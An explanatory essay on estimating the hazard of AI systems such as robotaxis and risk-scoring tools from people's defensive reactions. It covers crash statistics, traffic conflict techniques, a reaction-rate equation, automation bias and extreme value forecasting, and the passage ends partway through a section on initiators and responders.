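# Measuring the Hazard of AI Systems from the Reactions of Bystanders, Users and Counterparties

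## What does it mean to measure hazard by other people's reactions?

We can estimate how dangerous an AI system is by counting what people do to protect themselves from it. A van driver brakes for a robotaxi (a driverless taxi), a caseworker rejects a computer's risk score, a resident calls the emergency number, and an office worker gives up on software and finishes the job by hand. None of these people meant to evaluate anything, but each left a trace that others can count. Traffic engineers count swerves and hard braking for this reason. Search engine designers have long relied on implicit feedback, which is information about a system's quality inferred from what people do rather than from ratings they are asked to give.

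An obvious weakness of the method is that people sometimes react to harmless machines and fail to react to dangerous ones. How much this matters depends on what one wants to measure and what other measures are available.

### Too few injuries to count

The usual alternative is to wait for injuries and count them, which can take a very long time for a new system. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles before their record of deaths and injuries could demonstrate that they were reliable. For the fleets of that time, this meant decades or centuries of driving. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, gives the example of a fleet that would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to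 demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The sum behind that figure is short. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, uses it as a stopping rule for test drives, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets it out:

required distance = −ln(α) / A

A is the highest rate of hazardous events that the developer will accept, and α is the acceptable probability of passing a vehicle whose true rate is that high. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3. If A is 1.09 per 100 million miles, dividing 3 by A gives 275 million miles. The vehicle has to cover about three times the distance in which rate A would produce one event on average, without a single event. If an event happens, the vehicle fails the test. The developer can't keep driving until the average looks better, because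 that would raise the probability of passing a bad vehicle above α.

At least one operator has since driven far enough for such comparisons. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas.

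A single new city may have too few serious crashes to compare reliably. Waymo (2026) reported in a June post that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have about a 30% chance of having none. Crashes with any injury are more useful because there are more of them. Waymo's rates for Atlanta imply roughly 5 of these, compared with roughly 35 for human drivers, a difference too large to be luck.

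Other people's reactions are a surrogate measure of hazard, something frequent and observable that an analyst counts in place of a rare harm. Minor injuries, for example, are counted in place of serious ones. Defensive reactions are even more frequent than minor injuries, so in principle they could give a warning within weeks of a launch, before anyone has been hurt.

Like injury counts, counts of reactions mean little without the exposure, which is the number of miles, encounters, decisions or conversations in which the event could have happened. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes that involve automated driving systems, points out that comparing crash rates with those of human drivers requires the operator's mileage, so these comparisons cover only the operators that publish it. For a chatbot or a hiring tool, outsiders often know neither the number of conversations or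 decisions nor how many of them caused harm.

### Hazard, harm and the people in between

Hazard is a system's tendency to create situations that would cause harm if nobody else adjusted. Harm is the injury, loss or damage that actually occurs. If a robotaxi pulls out in front of a van, it has created a hazardous situation even if the van driver brakes in time to prevent harm.

A defensive reaction is anything another person or organisation does to protect itself or others from a system's behaviour. Those who react can be users, bystanders or counterparties. Bystanders are people whom a system affects although they did not choose to use it, such as the van driver. Counterparties are people or organisations that deal with the system or its operator and have interests of their own, such as an insurer that declines to cover a company's chatbot or a website that blocks an AI shopping agent.

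On the road, the typical reaction is evasive action, which means braking, swerving or stepping aside to avoid a collision. A cyclist who steers into traffic because a robotaxi has stopped in the cycle lane is taking evasive action.

An override is a person's decision to reject or replace what a system recommends or does. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines overrides at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For each call, workers see a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model computes from public records, and then decide whether the county should investigate. A worker who decides against investigating a high-scoring call has overridden the model.

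Complaints go to someone other than the system, as when a resident phones the city because driverless cars keep turning round in her dead-end street at night. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting a task done despite a system's behaviour. A doctor whose dictation software keeps getting a drug's name wrong may learn to leave a gap and type the name in afterwards. Because she no longer corrects the software, anyone who looked only at corrections would think it had improved.

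### Dangerous roads with good records

A dangerous thing can have an excellent safety record, because people who recognise the hazard may act to avoid harm. The geographer John Adams has made this argument about streets for decades. *Risky Business* (Adams 1999), an essay for the Adam Smith Institute, describes residential streets with fast traffic and few accidents. There are few accidents because parents forbid their children to cross, old people are afraid to, and fit adults cross quickly and carefully. Officials then classify the street as safe based on its accident record and see no reason to slow the traffic. Meanwhile, people on one side of the road no longer know their neighbours on the other because they avoid crossing.

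Adams observes that the cyclist takes the care around a truck, because the truck can do far more damage to the cyclist than the reverse. He extends this to other cases where whoever controls a large risk is well insulated from it, so the people exposed to the risk do the adjusting. The operator of an AI system is often in the truck driver's position towards bystanders.

The best-known evidence comes from a survey of English schoolchildren. In 1971 Mayer Hillman asked pupils how they got about and what they could do on their own. In 1990 Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg, in *One false move*, repeated the survey in the same schools, in five areas ranging from inner London to rural Oxfordshire. According to Adams's retrospective, *The demise of the free-range child*, the share of 7- and 8-year-olds who got to school without an adult fell from 80% in 1971 to 9% in 1990. Over the same period traffic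 in Britain nearly doubled and child road deaths nearly halved. *Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 1992) puts child road deaths at half the number of 1923, with more than 25 times the traffic.

The fall from 80% to 9% needs some care, since its size depends on the question. Shaw, Watson and colleagues (2013), in *Children's independent mobility*, a follow-up with new surveys from 2010, report several versions of it:

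| Measure | Age group | 1971 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 7–8 | 80% | 9% |
| Went to school without an adult (children's accounts) | 7 | 72% | 7% |
| Went to school without an adult (children's accounts) | 10–11 | 94% | 54% |
| Had permission to travel home alone (adults' accounts) | 7–8 | 80% | 19% |
| Had permission to travel home alone (adults' accounts) | all primary pupils | 86% | 35% |

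Shaw and colleagues describe the two headline figures as permission in one passage and as actual travel in another. The figures fit better with the children's accounts of what they did, so quoting 9% as the share of parents who gave permission would be a mistake. The samples were also small and not random. They consisted of 629 primary pupils in 1971 and 541 in 1990, from whole classes in a handful of schools. Still, the smallest of the drops for the youngest children is 61 percentage points, which is hard to explain by a quirk of sampling.

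So children did withdraw from the streets. Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg concluded that this was the main reason fewer of them died, while the government credited its road safety policy. The researchers' surveys cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in deaths. But the case does show that a halving of deaths is not evidence that the roads had become less dangerous if the people most at risk had left them.

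Counting the withdrawals instead would not be a reliable way to measure the danger either. Adams concedes in his essay that "Behaviour can be measured, but its causes can only be inferred," and the same surveys illustrate the problem. In 1990 German children in comparable areas had far more freedom than English ones, although German families owned at least as many cars. Between 1990 and 2010 English parents became less worried about traffic accidents, yet the share of primary pupils escorted to school rose from 64% to 77%. The share whose parents let them cross main roads alone also rose, from 22% to 36%, so two measures of parental caution moved in opposite directions. When Shaw and colleagues asked parents in 2010 why they collected their children, fear of traffic was the main worry, but two of the three most common answers were that they enjoyed the time with the child and that it got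 them out of the house.

The street argument also applies to robotaxis, with one adjustment. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault, but the count omits collisions that other drivers averted by braking. The count for the human drivers in the comparison omits them too. A crash rate 94% below theirs is strong evidence of less harm. To draw a conclusion about hazard, we would also need to know whether other road users adjust more or less around a robotaxi than around an ordinary car, and crash data alone cannot settle that.

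### The reaction rate

A small piece of algebra makes the problem exact. Let h be the share of a system's encounters that are hazardous. Let s, the detection rate, be the share of hazardous encounters in which people react, and let f, the false-alarm rate, be the share of harmless encounters in which people react anyway. The share of all encounters with a reaction is then

r = h·s + (1 − h)·f

The term h·s counts reactions to real hazards, and (1 − h)·f counts reactions when there was no hazard. An observer who divides the number of swerves or overrides by the exposure gets the reaction rate, r, but the quantity of interest is the hazard rate, h.

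Take three invented systems. System A creates a hazard in 2% of its encounters; people notice and react to 80% of the hazards, and they react needlessly in 1% of the harmless encounters. System B is worse, with hazards in 5% of encounters, but people react to only 30% of them. System C is the safest, at 1%, and people are as alert to its hazards as they are to System A's. They are also nervous about it, and react in 5% of the encounters in which nothing is wrong. In 10,000 encounters with each system, this happens:

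| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous encounters | 200 | 500 | 100 |
| Reactions to them | 160 | 150 | 80 |
| Harmless encounters | 9,800 | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Reactions to them | 98 | 95 | 495 |
| All reactions | 258 | 245 | 575 |
| Reaction rate r | 2.58% | 2.45% | 5.75% |
| Hazards with no reaction | 40 | 350 | 20 |

A regulator who ranked the hazard of the three systems by reaction rate would get the order exactly backwards. System B is the most hazardous but draws the fewest reactions, while System C is the safest and draws more than twice as many as either of the others.

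The numbers in this example were chosen to produce this result. If s and f were the same for all three systems, the ranking by reactions would be correct, provided that people react more readily to hazards than to harmless encounters (s greater than f). The method therefore works best for comparisons in which the people stay the same and only the system changes, such as two versions of the same software on the same streets in the same month. It works worst for comparisons between a familiar product and an unfamiliar one, or between one city and another. With outside estimates of s and f, an analyst can also solve the equation for h.

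Even a small false-alarm rate f can strongly affect the reaction rate, because f applies to every harmless encounter and nearly all encounters are harmless. If System A's hazard doubles from 2% to 4%, the reaction rate rises from 2.58% to 4.16%. If the hazard stays at 2% but people become a little jumpier, so that f rises from 1% to 3%, the reaction rate rises more, to 4.54%.

The same symbols describe Adams's streets. If every reaction prevents harm, harm occurs in a share h·(1 − s) of encounters. On a hypothetical fast road, 5% of crossings are hazardous and pedestrians avoid 99% of the hazards. On a quiet road, 0.5% are hazardous and pedestrians, being less careful, avoid 80%. The fast road has ten times the hazard but only 5 injuries per 10,000 crossings, compared with 10 on the quiet road.

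The equation treats every encounter as either hazardous or harmless and averages over people who may differ a great deal. A more serious limitation is that it covers only encounters that take place. It counts the adult's hurrying across the fast road as a reaction in r, but it leaves out the child who has to stay at home and the customer who closes her account rather than deal with a company's chatbot again. Such avoidance reduces exposure, so harm and reactions can both fall while the hazard stays the same.

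### Two ways for people to go wrong

Research in psychology and computer science on how people use automated advice describes two tendencies that distort s and f. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. In their review of this research, De-Arteaga and colleagues divide automation bias into omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot relies on the cockpit's automatic cues and stops looking for trouble himself. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary test because the software suggested it. In both cases nobody reacts to the hazard, so automation bias lowers s.

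Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid a system after seeing it make a mistake. It leads people to reject good advice along with bad. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants overrode highly reliable predictions. Those overrides are reactions without a hazard, and they raise f.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion probably each affect both s and f. Someone who overrides a tool at the slightest doubt will also catch more of its real errors, and someone who never overrides it produces no false alarms. Automation bias is paired with s and algorithm aversion with f because those are the effects that make the measurement less accurate.

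The two biases are special cases of distrust and deference. Distrust is any suspicion of a system that raises the false-alarm rate, and it can exist in people who have never seen the system err. Deference is trust in a system, or submission to it, that lowers the detection rate. People can defer to a system without believing it is right. In Allegheny County, for example, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave one of the highest-risk cases uninvestigated, and some workers may well let a doubtful score stand to avoid asking for it.

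A worker may also override the hotline score without doubting its accuracy. The score covers only one part of the decision, and she also has to consider the content of the call, the family's recent investigations and the county's limited staff. So f will be above zero even among people with no bias.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the answer, such as whether an aircraft has a fault or a patient has a disease. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do, such as sales, exam results or rearrest, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong and the user will sometimes see it. If that pattern holds generally, reaction counts would tend to understate the hazard of diagnostic tools and overstate that of predictive ones. However, the pattern may partly reflect which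 tasks researchers happened to choose.

Either error can develop gradually, which makes a falling reaction rate hard to interpret. Suppose the developer of System A fixes half of its faults, so that h drops from 2% to 1%. The reaction rate then falls from 2.58% to 1.79%. If the developer instead fixes nothing and users grow complacent, so that s drops from 80% to 40%, the reaction rate falls to 1.78%. The two cases would look the same on a chart of monthly overrides, but users would miss 120 hazards in every 10,000 encounters after growing complacent, compared with 20 after the repair.

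## Do swerves and hard braking predict crashes?

Traffic engineers have compared people's reactions with actual harm for more than fifty years. They have found that places with many near-collisions tend to have more crashes, so counts of swerves and hard braking can help a city decide which junctions to inspect first. Forecasting how many crashes a junction will have is much harder, because the number of near-collisions per crash depends on the drivers, the road and what the engineers count as a near-collision. Published figures range from about 4 to about 100,000 near-collisions per crash.

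### Counting near-collisions

In the late 1960s, Perkins and Harris, two researchers at General Motors, had observers at intersections record each time a driver braked or swerved to avoid another vehicle. Engineers usually credit them with first using near-collisions as a stand-in for crashes (Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*). During the 1970s, groups in North America and Europe developed their own versions of the method, called traffic conflict techniques. They defined a traffic conflict as a situation in which road users come so close that they risk colliding if nobody changes speed or direction.

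The American technique counts every evasive action as one conflict, according to a 2018 review, *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users*. A driver who brakes gently therefore counts the same as one who skids to a halt. Most other versions grade conflicts by severity, which requires measuring how close the road users came to crashing.

Time to collision is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their present speed and direction. The required deceleration is how hard the approaching driver must brake to avoid the crash. For a car closing on a vehicle ahead that keeps a steady speed or stands still, the formulas are:

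time to collision = gap / closing speed

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

Suppose a car is 20 m behind a stationary van and approaching it at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The time to collision is 20/10 = 2 seconds, and the required deceleration is 100/40 = 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. If the driver takes a second to react, only 10 m are left and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s².

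Post-encroachment time suits paths that cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the crossing point and the second one reaching it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car passes the same spot 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Unlike time to collision, it doesn't require guessing what would have happened. However, it can be known only after the event is over, which is too late to use it for a warning (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*).

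Christer Hydén and his colleagues in Sweden measured the time to collision when someone begins to brake or swerve, and called this the time to accident. In the early version for city junctions, a conflict was serious if the time to accident was below 1.5 seconds. When the researchers tried the technique on rural roads, they found they had to consider speed as well. A driver who starts braking 2 seconds before a collision must decelerate at 2.5 m/s² to avoid it when travelling at 10 m/s, but at 5 m/s² when travelling at 20 m/s. Hydén's 1987 technique scores each event by the time to accident and the speed just before the evasive action. Davis and colleagues note that the time to accident divided by the speed is inversely proportional to the required deceleration, so a score based on that ratio in effect measures how hard the driver had to brake.

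### Near misses that nobody notices

An analyst can use positions and speeds to calculate the deceleration a driver needs to avoid a collision, even if the driver never brakes. The same is true of time to collision and post-encroachment time, which measure proximity. The deceleration a driver actually uses is a different kind of evidence because it is a reaction, like a swerve or a pedestrian's sudden change of pace. Hydén's time to accident requires both a measure of proximity and a reaction, because it can't be recorded until somebody reacts.

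The 2018 review gives examples of how a count of evasive actions can mislead. Two road users may almost collide without either seeing the other, and the count will omit the event, which lowers the detection rate s in the reaction-rate equation. The count may also include a pedestrian who is running because she is late, which raises the false-alarm rate f.

Proximity measures avoid both errors, but they can miss danger when someone reacts well. If a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian who then waits a few seconds before walking on, the post-encroachment time is long and the event looks harmless. A cyclist who swerves early may leave the collision course before the time to collision gets short enough to count.

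One remedy is to require both a reaction and a small distance between the parties. In a study of vehicles and pedestrians, the Dutch researcher Güttinger defined a serious conflict as a sudden movement to avoid a collision when the two were within about a metre of each other. Davis and colleagues report that he found a clear association between these events and crashes. His definition still leaves out near misses that neither party notices, which may be the most dangerous kind.

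### What separates a near miss from a crash

In 1982 the engineer Ezra Hauer proposed a simple relationship:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

The formula is useful only if analysts can estimate the ratio precisely and the ratio is similar across places and years. Davis and colleagues worked out what the ratio depends on. They divide an encounter into the background conditions (such as the speeds and distances at the start), the evasive action (such as how hard the following driver brakes) and the outcome. They measure severity by the weakest evasive action that would prevent a crash under the given background conditions.

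Their analysis is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They define a close encounter as an event without a crash in which the next weaker evasive action would have led to one. For situations of a given severity, the ratio is then

crash-to-conflict ratio = share of drivers who brake too weakly / share who brake just hard enough

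The expected number of crashes is the number of close encounters at each severity multiplied by the ratio of crashes to close encounters at that severity, summed over all severities. The ratio depends on how people respond to danger, so it can differ between two places that are equally dangerous.

Counting near misses can make two junctions look equally dangerous when one has ten times as many crashes. Suppose each junction has 2,000 situations a year in which a driver has to brake hard, and at both, half of the drivers brake just hard enough, which makes 1,000 near misses. At the first junction, 0.1% of drivers brake too weakly, and there are 2 crashes. At the second, more drivers are looking at their phones, so 1% brake too weakly and there are 20 crashes.

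The number of swerves can fall even as crashes increase, because a driver who fails to react can turn a near miss into a crash. In the simplest case, every reaction prevents a crash and every failure to react results in one. If s is the share of hazardous encounters in which the driver reacts, the ratio of crashes to reactions is then (1 − s)/s. When s is 99%, 10,000 encounters produce 9,900 swerves and 100 crashes. If drivers become less attentive and s falls to 98%, the same number of encounters produces 9,800 swerves and 200 crashes, so crashes double while swerves fall by about 1%.

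Davis and colleagues also tried the method on video of drivers braking on Interstate 94 in Minnesota. For each car that stopped in time, they estimated how hard the driver braked and the least that would have been enough. They then asked how likely another driver would have been to brake less than that minimum, using results from tests in which researchers surprised drivers and measured their braking. Converted to metres, the estimates for five cars following one another were:

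| Following car | Deceleration used (m/s²) | Minimum needed (m/s²) | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.138 |

The probabilities add up to 0.142 expected crashes, and car 6 accounts for 97% of that. All five drivers had small safety margins, so a simple count would treat the five events as equal. The authors suggest that this uneven risk is why serious conflicts tend to track crashes more reliably than conflicts in general.

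In the same recordings, the three drivers who crashed had braked substantially harder than those who stopped in time, but still not hard enough to avoid crashing. Very hard braking may therefore be a sign that a crash was close, but it doesn't show that the driver coped well.

The calculation assumes that drivers on the motorway would brake much like the people in the surprise tests. It also assumes that a stronger evasive action never causes a crash that a weaker one would have avoided. The second assumption is reasonable for a car braking behind another, but less so for swerving, since a cyclist who swerves further may end up in front of a bus.

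### Ranking roads and junctions

Researchers have checked conflicts against crash records many times, mostly with encouraging results. The 2018 review found five studies of measures based on time to collision, and all reported a strong correlation with crashes, as did most studies of post-encroachment time. The exception was a 1996 study of pedestrians, in which time to collision was related to crashes but post-encroachment time was not. The reviewers found no study that validated measured deceleration, and none that focused on cyclists.

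They also concluded that the results are hard to compare. Some studies tested conflicts against recorded crashes, others tested them against crashes predicted from traffic volume, and others checked whether both measures changed in the same way after a road was altered. The studies also differed in the number of sites and hours of observation. Even a single study can be hard to summarise. The review lists a 1985 report by Migletz, Glauz and Bauer among those that found a strong correlation, whereas Davis and colleagues cite it for cases of positive, negative and no correlation.

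Studies also define conflicts differently. Arun, Haque and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures*, examined 386 studies of intersections from 2010 to 2019 and found that the cut-off for a conflict varied with the traffic environment, the data source and the purpose of the study. The Dutch technique treats a post-encroachment time below 1 second as critical, while Salah and colleagues cite a general threshold of up to 6 seconds. Different cut-offs can be justified, since a gap that is routine in slow, dense traffic would be alarming on a fast road. But they also mean that "conflicts per hour" may count quite different events in different studies.

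Güttinger suggested that, to be useful, conflicts should predict crashes better than traffic volume does, since volume is easier to measure. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) allows this comparison. Engineers built computer models of 83 intersections in British Columbia, simulated the morning rush hour at each and counted the conflicts between simulated cars. They compared the counts with crashes recorded in insurance claims.

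*Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, the Federal Highway Administration's summary of the results, reports a rank correlation of 0.463 between conflicts and crashes. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For data that roughly follow a bell curve, 0.463 means that of two intersections picked at random, the one with more conflicts also has more crashes about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes between intersections, while models based on traffic volume alone explained 68%, so conflicts failed Güttinger's test.

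The comparison somewhat disadvantaged conflicts as a predictor, because they came from a single simulated hour, while the traffic volumes covered whole days throughout the year. The simulation also produced too few conflicts between vehicles whose paths cross. More importantly, no real person swerved or braked in this study, so a poor result may be due to flaws in the simulation. The engineers simulated some of the intersections in four different programs, which produced 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts for the morning peak at one intersection. An earlier report from the U.S. Department of Transportation had set such simulations the more modest goal of ranking road designs in the same order as conflicts observed in the field would.

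Crash records are themselves a noisy standard. A junction that averages one crash a year will have none in some years and three in others, which weakens the correlation between conflicts and crashes even if conflicts measure the danger perfectly. According to the 2018 review, Migletz and colleagues found conflicts to be at least as good as past crashes for estimating how many crashes to expect.

### Hard braking from phones and connected cars

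Phones and cars now record braking on far more roads than observers could watch. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from Android Auto, the Google software that links a phone to a car's display. The method's main advantage is that hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did.

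In both Virginia and California, road segments with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps, lanes and bends. The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a segment with ten times as much hard braking had about 70% more crashes per mile in Virginia and only about 5% more in California. By comparison, California segments with a ramp had about 3.5 times as many crashes as those without one.

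Both coefficients are statistically significant, but with this many segments even a tiny effect can be. The California figure would be of little help in choosing between two similar roads. The relationship is easier to see at the extremes. At one merge near San Jose, an entrance and an exit are only about 100 metres apart, so fast-moving streams of traffic have to cross. The merge had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for California freeways. Because the researchers chose the site for its crash record, it illustrates the relationship but doesn't test it.

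The braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from the previous ten years. The study can therefore detect lasting features of a road, such as a short merge, but it can't show whether a change in braking signals a change in danger, which is what a regulator would most want to know after a robotaxi launch or a software update. The records also don't identify who caused the driver to brake.

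The link between hard braking and crashes also depends on where drivers brake. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. The two were strongly correlated, particularly for braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line. This is plausibly because drivers who brake close to the line are often just stopping for a red light, while those who brake hard further back may have met an unexpected queue.

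Some studies of hard braking don't test whether it predicts crashes. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) uses records of harsh manoeuvres from over 700,000 connected cars to predict where risky driving will occur, but does not check which of those manoeuvres were crashes. The researchers also removed the 1% of events with the highest forces to make the statistics more consistent. This is understandable if many of those readings were errors, but it probably removed real collisions too. A model like this may predict hard braking well, but a city would still need crash records to learn whether the model had found the dangerous places.

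On this evidence, hard braking is a reasonable way to choose roads for closer inspection, especially if the analyst looks for extreme values among roads of the same type. It is too weak a predictor of crashes for ranking two roads with similar braking rates, or for declaring a road safe because few drivers brake hard there.

### Near-crashes recorded inside the car

Roadside observers rarely see a crash, so naturalistic driving studies fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record their driving for months or years. The largest American study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program, equipped more than 3,300 vehicles in six states between 2010 and 2013. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study recorded 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes, or 3.6 near-crashes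 for every crash.

This ratio is very different from those in the conflict studies. The simulation of the 83 intersections produced about 20,000 conflicts per crash, and early work with the Swedish technique found about 100,000. Much of the gap comes from definitions. In the naturalistic study, a near-crash required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, while a crash could be any measurable contact with an object, or just a tyre leaving the road unintentionally. Many of these crashes would never appear in an insurance claim. Multiplying one study's conflicts by another study's ratio could give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

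Jiao and colleagues used the recordings to test how well several proximity measures detect developing danger. A version of time to collision that accounts for sideways as well as forward movement could catch at least 90% of the dangerous events, but about a third of its alarms were then false. A related measure, which divides the shortest distance between two road users by the rate at which that distance is shrinking, also caught at least 90%, with about a fifth of its alarms false. The researchers' own measure, which learns what spacing is normal in a given situation, did slightly better. No setting of the time-to-collision measure caught as many as 80% of the 93 events that involved crossing or turning.

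These results probably overstate how well all the measures perform. The recordings didn't identify which vehicle was involved in each event, so the researchers used agreement among the measures to identify it and dropped events without enough agreement. This helped reduce the test set from 4,875 events to 2,591. Only 110 of those were crashes. The rest were near-crashes, which annotators had identified partly by the driver's evasive manoeuvre. The test is good evidence that proximity measures pick out the moments when people swerve or brake hard, but we can't use it to estimate how many crashes to expect from a given number of such moments.

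Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-crashes as a stand-in for crashes. Near-crashes should occur often where crashes occur often, and the two should have similar causes. Most validation studies test only the first condition. The 2018 review found just two studies that compared how crashes and conflicts unfold. In one, researchers filmed four sites for 22 months to capture crashes, compared them with conflicts from 24 hours of observation, and found the two significantly similar.

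### Extrapolating to crashes

Extreme value theory offers a way to forecast crashes without first measuring a crash-to-conflict ratio. It is a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. The analyst records near misses at a junction, keeps those with a time to collision below some threshold, and fits a curve to how far below it they fall. The curve is then extended to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash. For a threshold of c seconds, the probability that a near miss below the threshold becomes a crash is

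p = (1 + ξ·c/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale, or how widely the values spread below the threshold, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes p = e^(−c/σ), and σ is the average distance below the threshold.

Suppose a camera records 200 near misses a day below a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and that they fall below it by an average of 0.15 seconds. If ξ is zero, p is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the forecast is 3.3 crashes a year. If the average shortfall is 0.20 seconds, the forecast is 40 crashes a year. That 0.05-second difference multiplies the forecast by twelve, and it could easily come from errors in tracking cars on video. Salah and colleagues cite work in which simple time-to-collision values below 1.5 seconds differed by about 20% from values that also allowed for sideways movement.

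The choice of threshold also affects the forecast. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, explain that a threshold that lets in too many ordinary events biases the forecast, while a stricter one leaves too few events to fit the curve reliably. Analysts often choose the threshold by looking at a graph, or take the most extreme 5%, 10% or 12% of events. The paper's model instead estimates the threshold along with its other parameters. At three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, its forecasts were closer to the recorded crashes than those from the usual methods.

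A recent test in Leeds was less successful than it appears. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated traffic at five junctions with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real driving. They applied extreme value theory to the simulated conflicts to forecast crashes, then compared the forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023. The forecasts for all five junctions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the true crash rate when the researchers fitted a curve to each of five simulation runs and averaged the results, but only three did when they combined the runs and fitted one curve.

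Those intervals are wide because there were few crashes. For a junction with one crash a year, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, so the test cannot distinguish a good forecast from a sensible guess. It does show that extrapolating from simulated near misses is better than counting simulated crashes, which gave 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that had fewer than three.

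The method can also give crashes a probability of zero. When ξ is negative, the fitted curve stops σ/|ξ| below the threshold. At one Leeds junction, the combined data gave a threshold of 1.5 seconds, σ of 0.42 and ξ of −0.33, so the curve stopped about 1.27 seconds below the threshold, at a time to collision of 0.23 seconds. Because the curve never reached zero, the forecast was no crashes, but the junction had two in three years. Campbell, Joksch and Green, who in 1996 were the first to apply extreme value theory to driving, had the same problem with data from instrumented cars, according to Davis and colleagues.

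Campbell and colleagues also saw a deeper problem, which is that the method assumes crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. If most near misses involve attentive drivers who react a little late, while most crashes involve drivers who never look up, then even a curve that fits the near misses perfectly is little help in predicting crashes. One remedy is to let the curve vary with an observable factor that distinguishes the two situations. Songchitruksa and Tarko did this with traffic flow in 2006, and their forecasts agreed with recorded crashes at some intersections but not others.

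Salah and colleagues describe work that applies these models to automated vehicles' sensor data to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. For the robotaxi's own crashes, the assumption that near misses and crashes come from a single process is especially doubtful. A robotaxi doesn't get drowsy or look at a phone, so a ratio taken from human drivers may overstate how often its near misses end in crashes. But if its software fails to recognise an object, the robotaxi may hit it without braking, and counts of ordinary near misses would not predict such a crash.

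## Are people reacting to what the machine did?

Records of hard braking show that a driver braked but not why. Suppose a driver swerves as he passes a robotaxi. He may be correcting his own drift out of the lane, the robotaxi may have edged towards him, or he may have seen the empty driver's seat and decided to keep his distance. The swerve is evidence of hazard only if the robotaxi's driving caused it. Otherwise it adds to the false-alarm rate f.

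The three explanations differ in what the driver would have done in other circumstances:

| Cause of the swerve | Robotaxi absent | Robotaxi holds its lane | Same driving, but with a person at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own mistake | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| The robotaxi's conduct | Doesn't swerve | Doesn't swerve | Swerves |
| Knowing that it has no driver | Doesn't swerve | Swerves | Doesn't swerve |

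A swerve can have more than one cause. If a robotaxi drifts slightly, a nearby driver may swerve further than he would for a human driver because he doubts that the software has seen him. Researchers can't replay the moment to separate these causes, so they either model what the driver would have done otherwise or compare many similar encounters.

### Initiators and responders

In a traffic conflict, the initiator is the road user whose movement creates the danger, and the responder is the one who has to avoid the collision. When a robotaxi pulls out in front of a van, the robotaxi is the initiator and the van driver is the responder. When a pedestrian runs out in front of a robotaxi, the robotaxi is the responder, and its hard braking is evidence about the pedestrian. An analyst measuring the robotaxi's hazard should therefore start with the conflicts it initiated.

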